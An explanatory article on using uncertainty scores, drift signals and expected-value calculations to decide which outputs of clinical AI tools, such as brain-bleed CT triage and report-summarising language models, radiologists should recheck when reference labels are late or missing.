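# Using uncertainty estimates to decide which clinical AI outputs people should check when labels are late or missing

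## Why clinical AI outputs need checking before their labels arrive

Uncertainty-ranked review is a way of deciding which outputs of a clinical AI system people should check when they cannot check them all. The system, or a second system that monitors it, gives each output an uncertainty score, which is meant to be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. Staff check the highest-scoring outputs first and work down until they run out of time. The method appeals to hospitals because they often find out whether an output was right only months later, or never, so they cannot look up the errors and fix them.

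Clinical AI systems read scans, estimate a patient's risk of some event, or handle medical text. Software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans is a convenient example because its answer is simple. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested one such commercial product, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on 2,919 head scans.

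The output of such a tool affects a patient after only a few steps. The scanner sends its images to the software, which returns "bleed" or "no bleed". Where the hospital uses the tool for triage, a "bleed" moves the scan to the top of the on-call radiologist's reading list, and a "no bleed" leaves it where it was. The radiologist reads the scan and writes a report, and emergency staff act on the report. A wrong "bleed" wastes the radiologist's attention and pushes other patients down the list, while a wrong "no bleed" makes the patient wait. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026), which is guidance for British hospitals, describes a hypothetical case in which the scan of a child with a brain bleed goes unreported for several hours because the triage tool is not approved for children and does not move the scan up.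 The radiographer had noticed the abnormality but assumed that the software would flag it.

To call an output wrong, someone needs a better answer to hold it against. That answer is the reference label: the best available verdict on the case, from pathology, follow-up or an expert reading. Prevalence is the share of scans that really show a bleed, and sensitivity is the share of those bleeds that the tool finds. A false alarm is a warning about nothing, here a "bleed" on a scan without one. (When a monitoring system marks AI outputs as doubtful, a mark on a correct output is a false alarm too.)

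Fang and colleagues sort their counts into "positive" and "negative", and the counts match the accuracies they give elsewhere only if those words refer to the tool's answers. On that reading, the tool found 783 of 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 60%, and raised a false alarm on 60 of 1,604 scans without a bleed, or just under 4%. Fang and colleagues also give prevalences close to those at their own institution: 30% in the emergency department, 15% among inpatients and 5% among outpatients. If the tool's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in all three settings, they give the following results for every 1,000 scans.

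| Setting | Bleeds | Found | Missed | False alarms | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 300 | 179 | 121 | 26 | 147 |
| Inpatient | 150 | 89 | 61 | 32 | 93 |
| Outpatient | 50 | 30 | 20 | 36 | 56 |

So the same software makes different errors depending on where it is used. Among emergency patients, about 15% of its "no bleed" answers are wrong. Among outpatients, about 2% of those answers are wrong, but more than half of its "bleed" answers are false alarms.

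Suppose radiologists have time to recheck 50 of every 1,000 outputs, which is their review budget. If staff choose these outputs at random, they will include about 3 of the 56 outpatient errors. A perfect ranking would select 50 errors. In the emergency department, even a perfect ranking would leave 97 of the 147 errors unchecked.

### Where the labels go missing

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe the labels that hospitals need after installing a tool as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". These problems have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

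Some labels come late because the disease takes time to show. In breast screening, a cancer that the AI missed may come to light only when the woman notices symptoms between screening rounds (an interval cancer). Nobody can measure a tool's sensitivity to interval cancers until they appear. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a case where a routine upgrade to a mammography system tripled the share of women the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. Staff could see this at once by counting outputs. If the upgrade had instead made the AI miss more cancers, the recall rate might have looked reassuringly low, and the missed women would have come back one at a time. Some delays are shorter. In the College's story of the child, the radiologist found the bleed later in the same shift.

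Other labels are missing because no one has time to make them. Fang and colleagues note that radiologists must annotate scans by hand, so most evaluations cover a small subset and give only a partial view of how a tool performs. Language models can now extract diagnoses from written radiology reports, which takes far less work. However, these labels aren't available until the report is written, and they include any errors the radiologist made in it.

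Negative cases are harder to check because often nobody looks at them again. If the AI and the radiologist both call a chest X-ray normal, no one orders the biopsy or further scan that might prove them wrong. If the AI clears normal films alone, there is no radiologist's opinion to compare with its output, so hospitals can't audit disagreements as they usually do. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the films that the AI called normal. Waiting for staff to report adverse events is a poor substitute, because they rarely report them for medical devices.

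The AI can also alter the outcome it predicts. Suppose a tool warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the patient recovers after a doctor gives antibiotics. The record then looks the same as one from a false alarm. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning, so adding staff or waiting longer will not produce the label. Imaging has a milder form of this problem. Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, point out that clinicians may adjust their reports to match the AI's output. A hospital that then evaluates the AI against those reports is partly comparing the AI's output with itself.

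### Checking before action and checking afterwards

Checking an AI output can help the patient or reveal a fault in the tool. If a radiologist doubts a "no bleed" result while the patient is still in the emergency department, they can change that patient's treatment. Reviewing last month's outputs is too late to do much for most of those patients, but the radiologist may discover that the tool fails on scans from one machine and have it repaired or switched off.

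A check before action has to happen in the minutes or hours before someone treats the patient, and it has to work without a reference label, because the check is itself an attempt to get one. An audit can wait for pathology results, and it can use a sample chosen for what it teaches about the tool, even if another sample would contain more errors. An uncertainty score is available as soon as the output is, so a hospital can use it for either purpose, but a score that works well for one may work badly for the other. For example, reviewing the most uncertain cases is a good way to catch mistakes, but the error rate among those cases is a misleading estimate of the tool's overall error rate.

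### Monitoring a tool without labels

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026), an educational article in *RadioGraphics*, makes the most direct recent proposal for using uncertainty in this way. It places human oversight on a spectrum with five positions, in order: human in the loop, in a parallel loop, on the loop, over the loop, and out of the loop. In the usual engineering sense, a person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, a person on the loop supervises a running system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person out of the loop does neither. Moving toward "out of the loop" saves staff verification work and gives the software more autonomy, but increases risk.

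For high-stakes imaging, the article favours a human on the loop, which is a looser arrangement than the one regulators describe. According to the BMJ (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone uses them. A ranking would add little if clinicians scrutinised every output with equal care, but the case for ranking assumes that they can't.

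A supervisor on the loop needs something to watch, and the article offers two signals that do not require labels. One is temporal stability: whether the tool's inputs and outputs keep the same pattern from one period to the next. The other is predictive divergence, which in this version compares the tool's current predictions with a baseline recorded when the hospital began to use it. A common yardstick for both is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q lie:

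JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)) over all possible values x. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

In the article's example, a scanner receives a software update in week 6, and the divergence for its scans crosses the alarm threshold in week 7. Staff look for the cause and pause the triage AI while they correct errors in how the images are prepared. By week 10, the AI is back in service and the divergence has returned to normal. Staff need to find the cause because a faulty algorithm and a faulty data pipeline can set off the same alarm but need different repairs.

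Both signals go back to the 2023 paper by researchers at CARPL.ai, a radiology-AI vendor in New Delhi. That paper defined predictive divergence differently, as the distance between the main model's predictions and those of two other models doing the same job. The researchers ran three commercial models on 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic, looking for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The X-rays dated from August to October 2019 and from February to June 2020, and the clinic's first COVID-19 wave began in June 2020. Between May and June, the main model's output distribution shifted by 0.435, compared with 0.105 the month before. *Ensuring Real-Time Reliability* (Khubchandani, Venugopal and colleagues, 2024) presented the same data as evidence that the two signals detect performance problems without labels.

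The data don't quite support that. A pandemic of lung disease would change the outputs of even a perfect chest X-ray model. The comparisons between models also conflict. The main model's divergence from one companion rose from 0.116 at the start to 0.272 in June, which on the paper's reasoning suggests falling accuracy, but its divergence from the other fell from 0.547 to 0.173, which suggests rising accuracy. Venugopal and colleagues suspect that the second companion had been calling consolidation too readily all along, and that the pandemic made it look right. They may well be right, but checking this requires reference labels. The signals were still useful because they showed that something had changed.

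A radiologist can't use either signal to decide which of yesterday's scans to reopen, because each describes a whole stream of cases. The *RadioGraphics* article adds uncertainty as a third element, to help staff decide what to review first when labels are late or not feasible to obtain. Each output has its own uncertainty score, so a hospital can sort outputs by that score.

### What the College and the FDA ask for

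The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to audit AI outputs regularly against a reference standard where they can, ideally pathology or the patient's final outcome, and otherwise the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. Departments should also track how often people disagree with the AI's output, compare results across scanners and image-processing software, look for repeated kinds of error, and watch for changes in the patients who are referred. Updates need especially close checking. In one of the College's case studies, the old and new versions of a tool that measures lung nodules found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change follow-up.

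In a sample protocol for pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse), the errors that staff can find depend on which cases they review. In the simple form, they review every chest X-ray that the AI flagged over some period, so they can measure how many flags were right but can't find cases the AI missed. The fuller form uses software to search the radiologists' reports, match them to the AI's findings and pick out discrepancies for an expert to resolve. This finds only the AI misses that the reporting radiologist caught. If the AI and the radiologist both missed a pneumothorax, the protocol counts the case as a true negative. The College suggests that a rise in the disagreement rate from 3% to 8% over two audits could prompt a targeted review.

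The College's instructions and their four appendices do not mention confidence or uncertainty scores. Under the guidance, departments should set audit priorities by application, with frequent audits for tools that detect acute findings such as pneumothorax and lighter audits where less is at stake. The guidance does not include a method for choosing which outputs of a single tool to check.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, explains that monitoring AI tools during use is a key feature of the US FDA's "total product life cycle" approach. Fang and colleagues describe a more recent FDA proposal that covers continuous monitoring after installation and risk assessment for individual cases. Manufacturers can also file a plan of future changes with their first application and later retrain the model within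 that plan without new approval. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) says they should state in advance how they will measure performance and in which patient groups. Practice is well behind, however. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes hospitals as still relying on informal feedback, retrospective audits and adverse-event reports. Much of this monitoring depends on labels the hospitals lack.

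### The argument for ranking by uncertainty

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that medical AI should be able to say "I don't know" and pass a case to a person, just as a physician who faces an unusual case asks a colleague. When they wrote, four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for doing so. Using this idea to allocate a review budget depends on four premises.

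1. Wrong outputs get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. A wrong output with a low score is a confident error, and a reviewer who starts from the top of the list may never reach it. Such errors do occur: the five models that Fang and colleagues set to watch the brain-bleed tool unanimously agreed with it on 138 of its 592 mistakes.

2. This still holds for today's patients. Developers test a score on past cases, and hospitals then go on to change their scanners, their software and the mix of people they treat.

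3. Reviewers correct what they are shown. A radiologist who looks again at a wrong "no bleed" and agrees with it has used up part of the budget and helped nobody.

4. The errors left unreviewed are few enough to accept. Somebody has to decide how many that is, and has to estimate the number from cases that nobody has checked.

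## What an uncertainty score measures and how it is computed

Developers base uncertainty scores on quantities they hope rise and fall with error, because measuring error directly requires a reference label. They may measure how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, how much the answer changes when they alter the model or the image, how little the case resembles the training data, or how often other models give a different answer. The measures a hospital can use depend largely on how much access the vendor gives it to the model.

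### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself. For example, a faint bright patch on a head CT may be blood or calcium, and the image may not contain enough information to tell which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when a tool trained on adults is given an infant's scan.

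In the usual account, more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022), who reviewed 130 medical-imaging studies in *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, add that only more precise measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. They expect epistemic uncertainty to be high for images from an unfamiliar hospital or machine, and for diseases absent from the training data. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, relates aleatoric uncertainty to the doubts doctors already have because of biological variability, and epistemic uncertainty to those they have because of gaps in medical knowledge. Fan treats uncertainty about patients unlike those in past studies as a third kind, distributional uncertainty, which many other researchers count as epistemic.

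The distinction would help a reviewer if scores reflected it reliably. A radiologist may find the infant's scan easy to read even though the model had little relevant training data. Looking again at the image with the faint patch may not help, and the patient may need another scan.

### One model, one pass

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the probability of the top answer. Another is the entropy of the whole set:

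H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The sum runs over the possible answers c, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is zero when one answer has a probability of 1. With two possible answers, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has a probability of 0.5.

For a yes-or-no question, entropy and the score based on the top answer's probability rank cases in the same order, because both depend only on how close the probability is to 0.5. With three or more possible answers, the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.5 bits, even though the top answer has a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

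Both scores also rely on the tool reporting its most probable answer. A triage tool might instead report "bleed" whenever the probability of a bleed passes 0.2, to miss fewer bleeds. By the tool's own probabilities, a report of "bleed" would be wrong 70% of the time at 0.3 and only 30% of the time at 0.7, even though the entropy is the same.

These scores require little extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities. However, they come from a single network, and another network trained on the same data and just as accurate overall might have given quite different probabilities for the same patient. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues class them as measures of aleatoric uncertainty only.

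### Several versions of the model

Developers can compare several versions of a network to see how much an answer depends on the particular one used. Monte Carlo dropout does this with less computation than training several networks. During training, dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same case many times and compare the results.

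Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) used the technique in *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts*, where a model sorts cysts into low and high risk of cancer. Each unit had a 30% chance of being switched off, and each case went through the network 30 times. They paired every pass with each of the system's 47 decision trees, which gave 1,410 predictions for each patient.

Dropout became popular because it is simple and works well (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*). However, developers must have trained the network with dropout, and staff must be able to run it with dropout on, which excludes most purchased products. Developers also have to choose the dropout rate and where in the network to apply it, and Lambert and colleagues note that finding good settings isn't straightforward. The scores depend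 on these settings as well as on the patient.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting values. Developers already used ensembles to improve accuracy, and *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced them as a way to measure uncertainty. The networks need no special design, but developers must train each one and run every new case through all of them. A shallow ensemble avoids much of this work because its members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers.

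Both techniques produce N sets of probabilities for one case, p₁ to p_N. The standard calculation, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, has four steps:

1. Average the N sets of probabilities to get p̄.
2. Take the entropy of the average, H(p̄). This is the total uncertainty.
3. Take the entropy of each set separately and average the results, (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ). This is the aleatoric part.
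4. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The remainder is the epistemic part, which measures how much the members disagree.

### Four members and three scans

Suppose a deep ensemble has four members, and each estimates the probability that a head scan shows a bleed. In case A, all four give 0.5. In case B, two give 0.05 and two give 0.95. In case C, all four give 0.97, but the scan shows no bleed.

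| Score | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a bleed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| One minus top-class probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Total uncertainty (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Aleatoric part (bits) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Epistemic part, or disagreement (bits) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Total uncertainty ranks A and B tied at the top of the review list. Disagreement ranks B first but gives A a score of zero, the same as C. A hospital that ranked by disagreement alone would therefore treat A's coin-toss output as one of its safest. A hospital that used only one of the four members would miss most of the uncertainty in B, because each member alone gives a fairly confident answer, with an entropy of 0.29 bits.

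None of the scores flags case C. All four members could also give 0.97 for a scan where there really is a bleed. Every score in the table is calculated from the four outputs alone, so both scans would get the same scores, as they would with any other formula that uses only those outputs.

Case C can also occur when the ensemble works properly. If the probabilities are accurate, 3 of every 100 scans with an output of 0.97 have no bleed, and all three get a low uncertainty score. But an ensemble can make many more such errors than its probabilities imply, because its members usually learn from the same scans and labels. If those scans include no subtle bleeds, or the labels are wrong, every member can learn the same mistake.

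### Whether the two kinds can be separated

The aleatoric and epistemic scores that the four steps produce tend to rise and fall together on real images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested twelve methods that give a range of predictions for each case, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It compared how the two scores ranked the photographs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same order and 0 means no relation.

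Some of this overlap is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are relatively rare in ImageNet, so a model gets little training on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 and attribute the rest to the formulas. The figures may differ for CT scans in a hospital, but if they are similar, switching from one score to the other would change few of the cases that staff review.

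Christensen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the arithmetic. Suppose three members of an ensemble give a probability of exactly 1 and the fourth gives 0.9. The formulas assign 0.12 bits to the aleatoric part and only 0.05 bits to the epistemic part, although most people would attribute the uncertainty to disagreement, since three members have no uncertainty. An ensemble of N members can't produce some combinations of the two values when the aleatoric part is at most 1/N bits. For four members the limit is 0.25 bits, so case C falls within the restricted range.

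Larger networks tend to be more confident, which pushes more of their cases into this range. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged their networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, although the networks became better at recognising unfamiliar images. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share again. These tests also used everyday images (small pictures of objects and handwritten digits).

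Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) illustrates this with a more extreme version of case B, in which only two models still fit the data, and one gives a probability of 0 while the other gives 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. A third definition uses distance from the training data, so the answer depends on how many similar cases the model has seen.

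The meaning of aleatoric uncertainty is just as unsettled. A straight line can't fit a curved pattern however much data there is, but the remaining error is irreducible only if the model has to be a straight line. Similarly, the ambiguity of the faint patch on the CT is irreducible if the radiologist has only that scan, but reducible if an MRI is available.

Kirchhof and colleagues still want to keep both terms because they quickly convey what a score is for, but they ask researchers to define the terms each time and name the task. Other work tries to fix the measurement. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes the overlap to calculating both scores from the same predicted probabilities, and proposes models that separate the two sources from the start.

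*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model of this kind. Its epistemic score is the variance between ensemble members, and its aleatoric score comes from a measure of ambiguity that the model learns separately. The epistemic score tracked the model's errors, while the aleatoric score was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. Developers can therefore design a model to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but a hospital can't add that design to a product it has already bought.

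Others change the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) replaces entropy with variance. For a yes-or-no question, the split becomes:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the total, and the terms on the right are the aleatoric part and the epistemic part, in that order. In case B the total is 0.25, of which about 0.20 is epistemic. One argument for the change is that the entropy version doesn't reach its maximum under complete ignorance. If complete ignorance means giving equal weight to every probability between 0 and 1, this is true of both versions. Disagreement is then 0.28 bits, compared with 0.71 bits in case B, and the epistemic variance is about 0.08, compared with about 0.20.

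*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) offers a way to choose between such formulas by deriving the measures of uncertainty from the loss function, which sets the penalty for a wrong prediction. A logarithmic penalty leads to entropy, and a squared-error penalty leads to variance. Neither choice changes the set of outputs for any of the three cases, so case C still gets a low score.

### Altering the image

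Test-time augmentation runs the same model on several copies of an image, each slightly rotated, cropped or brightened. The uncertainty score is the spread of the K outputs p_k, for example their variance (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)². The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the alterations must not change the correct answer. A left-right flip is harmless for many photographs, but it puts the heart on the wrong side of a chest X-ray.

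In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) developed a related score for chest X-rays. They run the model on the whole image, then on enlarged crops of its four quarters and its centre, and average the five crop results. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the whole-image probabilities and this average. If the model predicts several findings, the score is the average divergence across them. Hospitals can use the same measure to compare one month's outputs with another's.

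This takes six passes. Mahbub and colleagues processed 25,596 X-rays in about 8 minutes, compared with about 39 minutes for Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes. They found the score less dependable for small findings such as lung nodules, probably because a nodule in one corner of the image is missing from most of the crops, so the results can differ sharply even when the whole-image output is right.

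### Distance from the training data

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it computes any probabilities. Images that look alike to the network have similar features, so developers can measure how far a new case lies from the cases used in training. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

d(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the feature list of the new image, μ_c is the average feature list of training images with answer c, and Σ describes how the features vary and which ones vary together. A difference counts more in a feature that varies little among the training images. The basic calculation adds little computation to a single pass through the network, but it requires the network's features for both the new case and the training data, which vendors normally do not share.

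This score doesn't depend on the output probabilities, so it can sometimes flag a case like C. If the four members were trained only on adults and gave 0.97 to an infant's scan, the distance might be large. The distance would probably be small for an adult's scan with a calcified spot that looks like blood, since nothing else about that scan is unusual.

Mucsányi and colleagues found that distance and ordinary confidence carry different information, with a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score and the score from a plain single network. They suggest pairing such scores instead of splitting one score in two. On its own, the Mahalanobis score could not separate correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary images. It was the best of their methods at detecting artificially corrupted images, but they had tuned it on corruption of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared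 when the severity changed.

### When the product gives only an answer

Many hospitals can't get even the output probabilities. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a Siemens Healthineers product for detecting brain bleeds that displays a single image marked either "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed". Only an extended prototype provides a confidence score.

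One solution is to build a second system and compare its answers with the product's, as Fang and colleagues did with the five networks that watched their brain-bleed tool. The networks have different designs and learned from 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition. Each network reads the same scan as the commercial tool and answers "bleed" or "no bleed". The agreement score is the share of the five that match the tool's answer:

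agreement = (number of matching answers) / 5

Low agreement means high uncertainty. The hospital doesn't need access to the tool's internal workings, but it does need labelled scans to train the five networks, and it has to repeat the work for every kind of tool it wants to monitor. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the benefit of more training scans began to level off after about 10,000, and four or five networks were a reasonable starting number.

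With five networks, the score has only six possible values, so many cases on a review list will have the same score. Staff must also decide what counts as low agreement. Fang and colleagues set different limits for "bleed" and "no bleed" answers, based on the tool's accuracy at each level of agreement and on advice from radiologists. They marked a "bleed" as doubtful if no more than two of the five networks agreed, but a "no bleed" only if none did, so a "no bleed" that four networks contradicted didn't count as doubtful.

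The tool made 138 mistakes on the 1,617 scans where all five networks agreed with it, and these are real examples of case C. If "positive" again means the tool's answer, 117 of the mistakes were missed bleeds, out of 964 scans that the tool and all five networks called clear. So about 12% of the unanimous "no bleed" answers were wrong. The share would be lower in most hospital departments, because bleeds are less common there than in the test set, where 45% of scans showed one. Most of the 138 scans had extremely faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood, which misled both the tool and the networks. The vendor has not disclosed the tool's training data, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out that it included the same competition scans.

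The methods for images differ widely in what they require:

| Method | What the hospital needs | Work for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability or entropy | Output probabilities | One pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network trained with dropout, and control over how it runs | Many passes, often 30 |
| Deep ensemble | Several trained networks, or the data to train them | One pass per network |
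| Test-time augmentation | Output probabilities | One pass per altered copy |
| Distance from training data | Internal features of the new case and the training data | One pass |
| Agreement with outside models | The tool's answer, and labelled cases to train the other models | One pass per outside model |

Conformal prediction is not a rival to these scores, since it takes one of them and turns it into a set of possible answers.

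### Scores for language models

A language model that summarises a patient's notes produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token has a probability that depends on the text before it. The simplest score for a whole answer is the average surprise per token:

−(1/L) Σ log p(tⱼ | earlier text)

Dividing by L, the number of tokens, prevents long answers from looking uncertain merely because more probabilities are multiplied together. The score takes little extra computation if the vendor exposes token probabilities, but it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. If a model splits its probability between "no bleeding" and "no evidence of haemorrhage", the score rises even though both phrases mean the same thing.

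Stated confidence works with any model that returns text. A user asks the model to include a percentage with its answer, or asks it afterwards whether a claim is likely to be true. This takes at most one short extra request. However, the percentage is also generated text, so it may not match the probabilities the model used to write the answer. A variant called P(True) avoids this by showing the model its main answer alongside some alternatives and using the probability that the next token is "True" as the score, which requires access to token probabilities.

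Another approach is to submit the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks each token, and compare the answers. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simple version that counts words. It pools the answer with the repeated samples and estimates how common each token t is:

p̂(t) = (count(t) + 1) / (total tokens + size of vocabulary)

Adding 1 keeps every probability above zero. The method also adds up the probabilities of words with nearly the same meaning, so a synonym doesn't count as a contradiction. The token's score is the negative logarithm of the result. If a drug appears in the answer but in none of the samples, its name gets a high score. The model has to write every sample in full, so ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one answer.

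Semantic entropy compares whole answers by their meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced the current version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers to a question and then group the ones that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if the first is true the second must be true, and the reverse. A language model or a smaller specialised model makes these comparisons. The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups:

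SE = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

The standard version computes p(g) from the token probabilities of the answers in group g. GPT-4 did not expose those probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests, so they also developed a discrete version, in which p(g) is the share of sampled answers in the group. The discrete version performed about as well, and it works with a closed product that doesn't expose token probabilities.

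Suppose a doctor asks a model which dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, a patient takes. Of ten sampled answers, all worded differently, six give 5 mg, three give 2.5 mg and one states that the patient has stopped taking it. The discrete semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers gave 5 mg in different words, the entropy would be zero. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give 3.3 bits in both cases, and the doctor couldn't tell conflicting answers from harmless differences in wording.

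The grouping can also separate answers whose differences probably don't matter. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and signalled uncertainty. Clinical text often varies in detail like this. "Small left pleural effusion" entails "left pleural effusion", but not the other way round, so a strict comparison would separate them.

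A long summary needs extra steps, because two summaries can differ in what they mention without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into single factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the method computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average over its questions. A reviewer can then see which sentence to check, but a summary with 20 claims and two questions per claim would require 120 new answers.

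Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change at random from one attempt to the next. It does not help with errors the model repeats. If a model has learned an outdated dose from its training text, all ten answers may contain that dose, which would make the semantic entropy zero.

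## What a review queue should be ranked by

A hospital deciding which scan to reopen has to consider the patient and the reviewer as well as the model's uncertainty. Four quantities matter, and they are easy to confuse. Uncertainty reflects the model's level of confidence in its output. The probability of error is how often similar outputs are wrong, which can be high even when uncertainty is low. Harm is what the error would do to the patient if nobody caught it. The chance of correction is how likely a reviewer is to correct a wrong output after looking at it.

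### The value of one check

If nobody checks an output, the patient faces an expected harm equal to the probability of error times the cost of the error. A check removes only the part of that harm that the reviewer corrects, and it uses up the reviewer's time. So:

value of a check = P(error) × cost of the error × P(reviewer corrects it) − cost of the reviewer's time

Suppose a head-CT tool outputs "bleed" whenever its probability p of a bleed is above 0.5, and that p is accurate. A missed bleed causes 20 units of harm and a false alarm causes 1. Both harm values and the three scans below are illustrative. Scan C is so degraded that a radiologist who looks again will correct an error only one time in ten.

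| | Scan A | Scan B | Scan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bleed | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tool's answer | No bleed | Bleed | No bleed |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of error | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Expected harm | 2.0 | 0.45 | 9.0 |
| Chance that a reviewer corrects an error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of a check, before the reviewer's time | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.9 |

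Ranking by entropy ties B and C for first and puts A last. Ranking by expected harm puts C first, then A, then B. If we also account for the chance of correction, A is the best scan to check and C is worth half as much. If each check takes radiologist time worth 0.5 units, the net value of checking is 1.3 for A, 0.4 for C, and slightly below zero for B.

Ranking by entropy gives the same order as ranking by value only under fairly strict conditions. The question must have two possible answers, the tool must report the more probable one, and its probabilities must correctly rank cases by their chance of error. Every error must be equally harmful, reviewers must be equally likely to correct any of them, and every check must take the same time. Entropy then rises and falls with the probability of error, which is the only part of the value formula that varies between cases.

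Brain-bleed triage does not meet the condition about the harm of errors. At the accuracy that Fang and colleagues measured, 1,000 outpatient scans would produce 20 missed bleeds and 36 false alarms. If each missed bleed counts as 20 units of harm and each false alarm as 1, the missed bleeds account for 400 units and the false alarms for 36. A ranking that found every false alarm and no missed bleeds would catch 64% of the errors but prevent about 8% of the harm.

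When some errors do more harm than others, the ranking also depends on the size of each probability, not only on their order. If scans like A really showed a bleed 2% of the time instead of 10%, checking one would be worth 0.36 before subtracting the reviewer's time, and A would fall below B. If checking times differ, a hospital that budgets in minutes should rank scans by value per minute. For example, if A takes three minutes and a complicated scan worth 2.4 takes twelve, a radiologist with twelve minutes could check four scans like A, worth 7.2 in total, instead of the complicated one.

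Sometimes the hospital can do better by changing the tool's cut-off than by reviewing its outputs. The expected harm is 20p for answering "no bleed" and 1 − p for answering "bleed", so "bleed" has the lower expected harm whenever p is above 1/21, or about 0.05. Changing the answer for scan A would cut its expected harm from 2.0 to 0.9 without using anyone's time. For scan C, it would cut the expected harm from 9.0 to 0.55, whereas a review would remove only a tenth of the 9.0. However, the vendor may not let the hospital move the cut-off. A much lower cut-off could also send so many scans to the top of the reading list that a place there no longer saved much time, and each false alarm would then do more than 1 unit of harm.

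### Rescreening Pap slides

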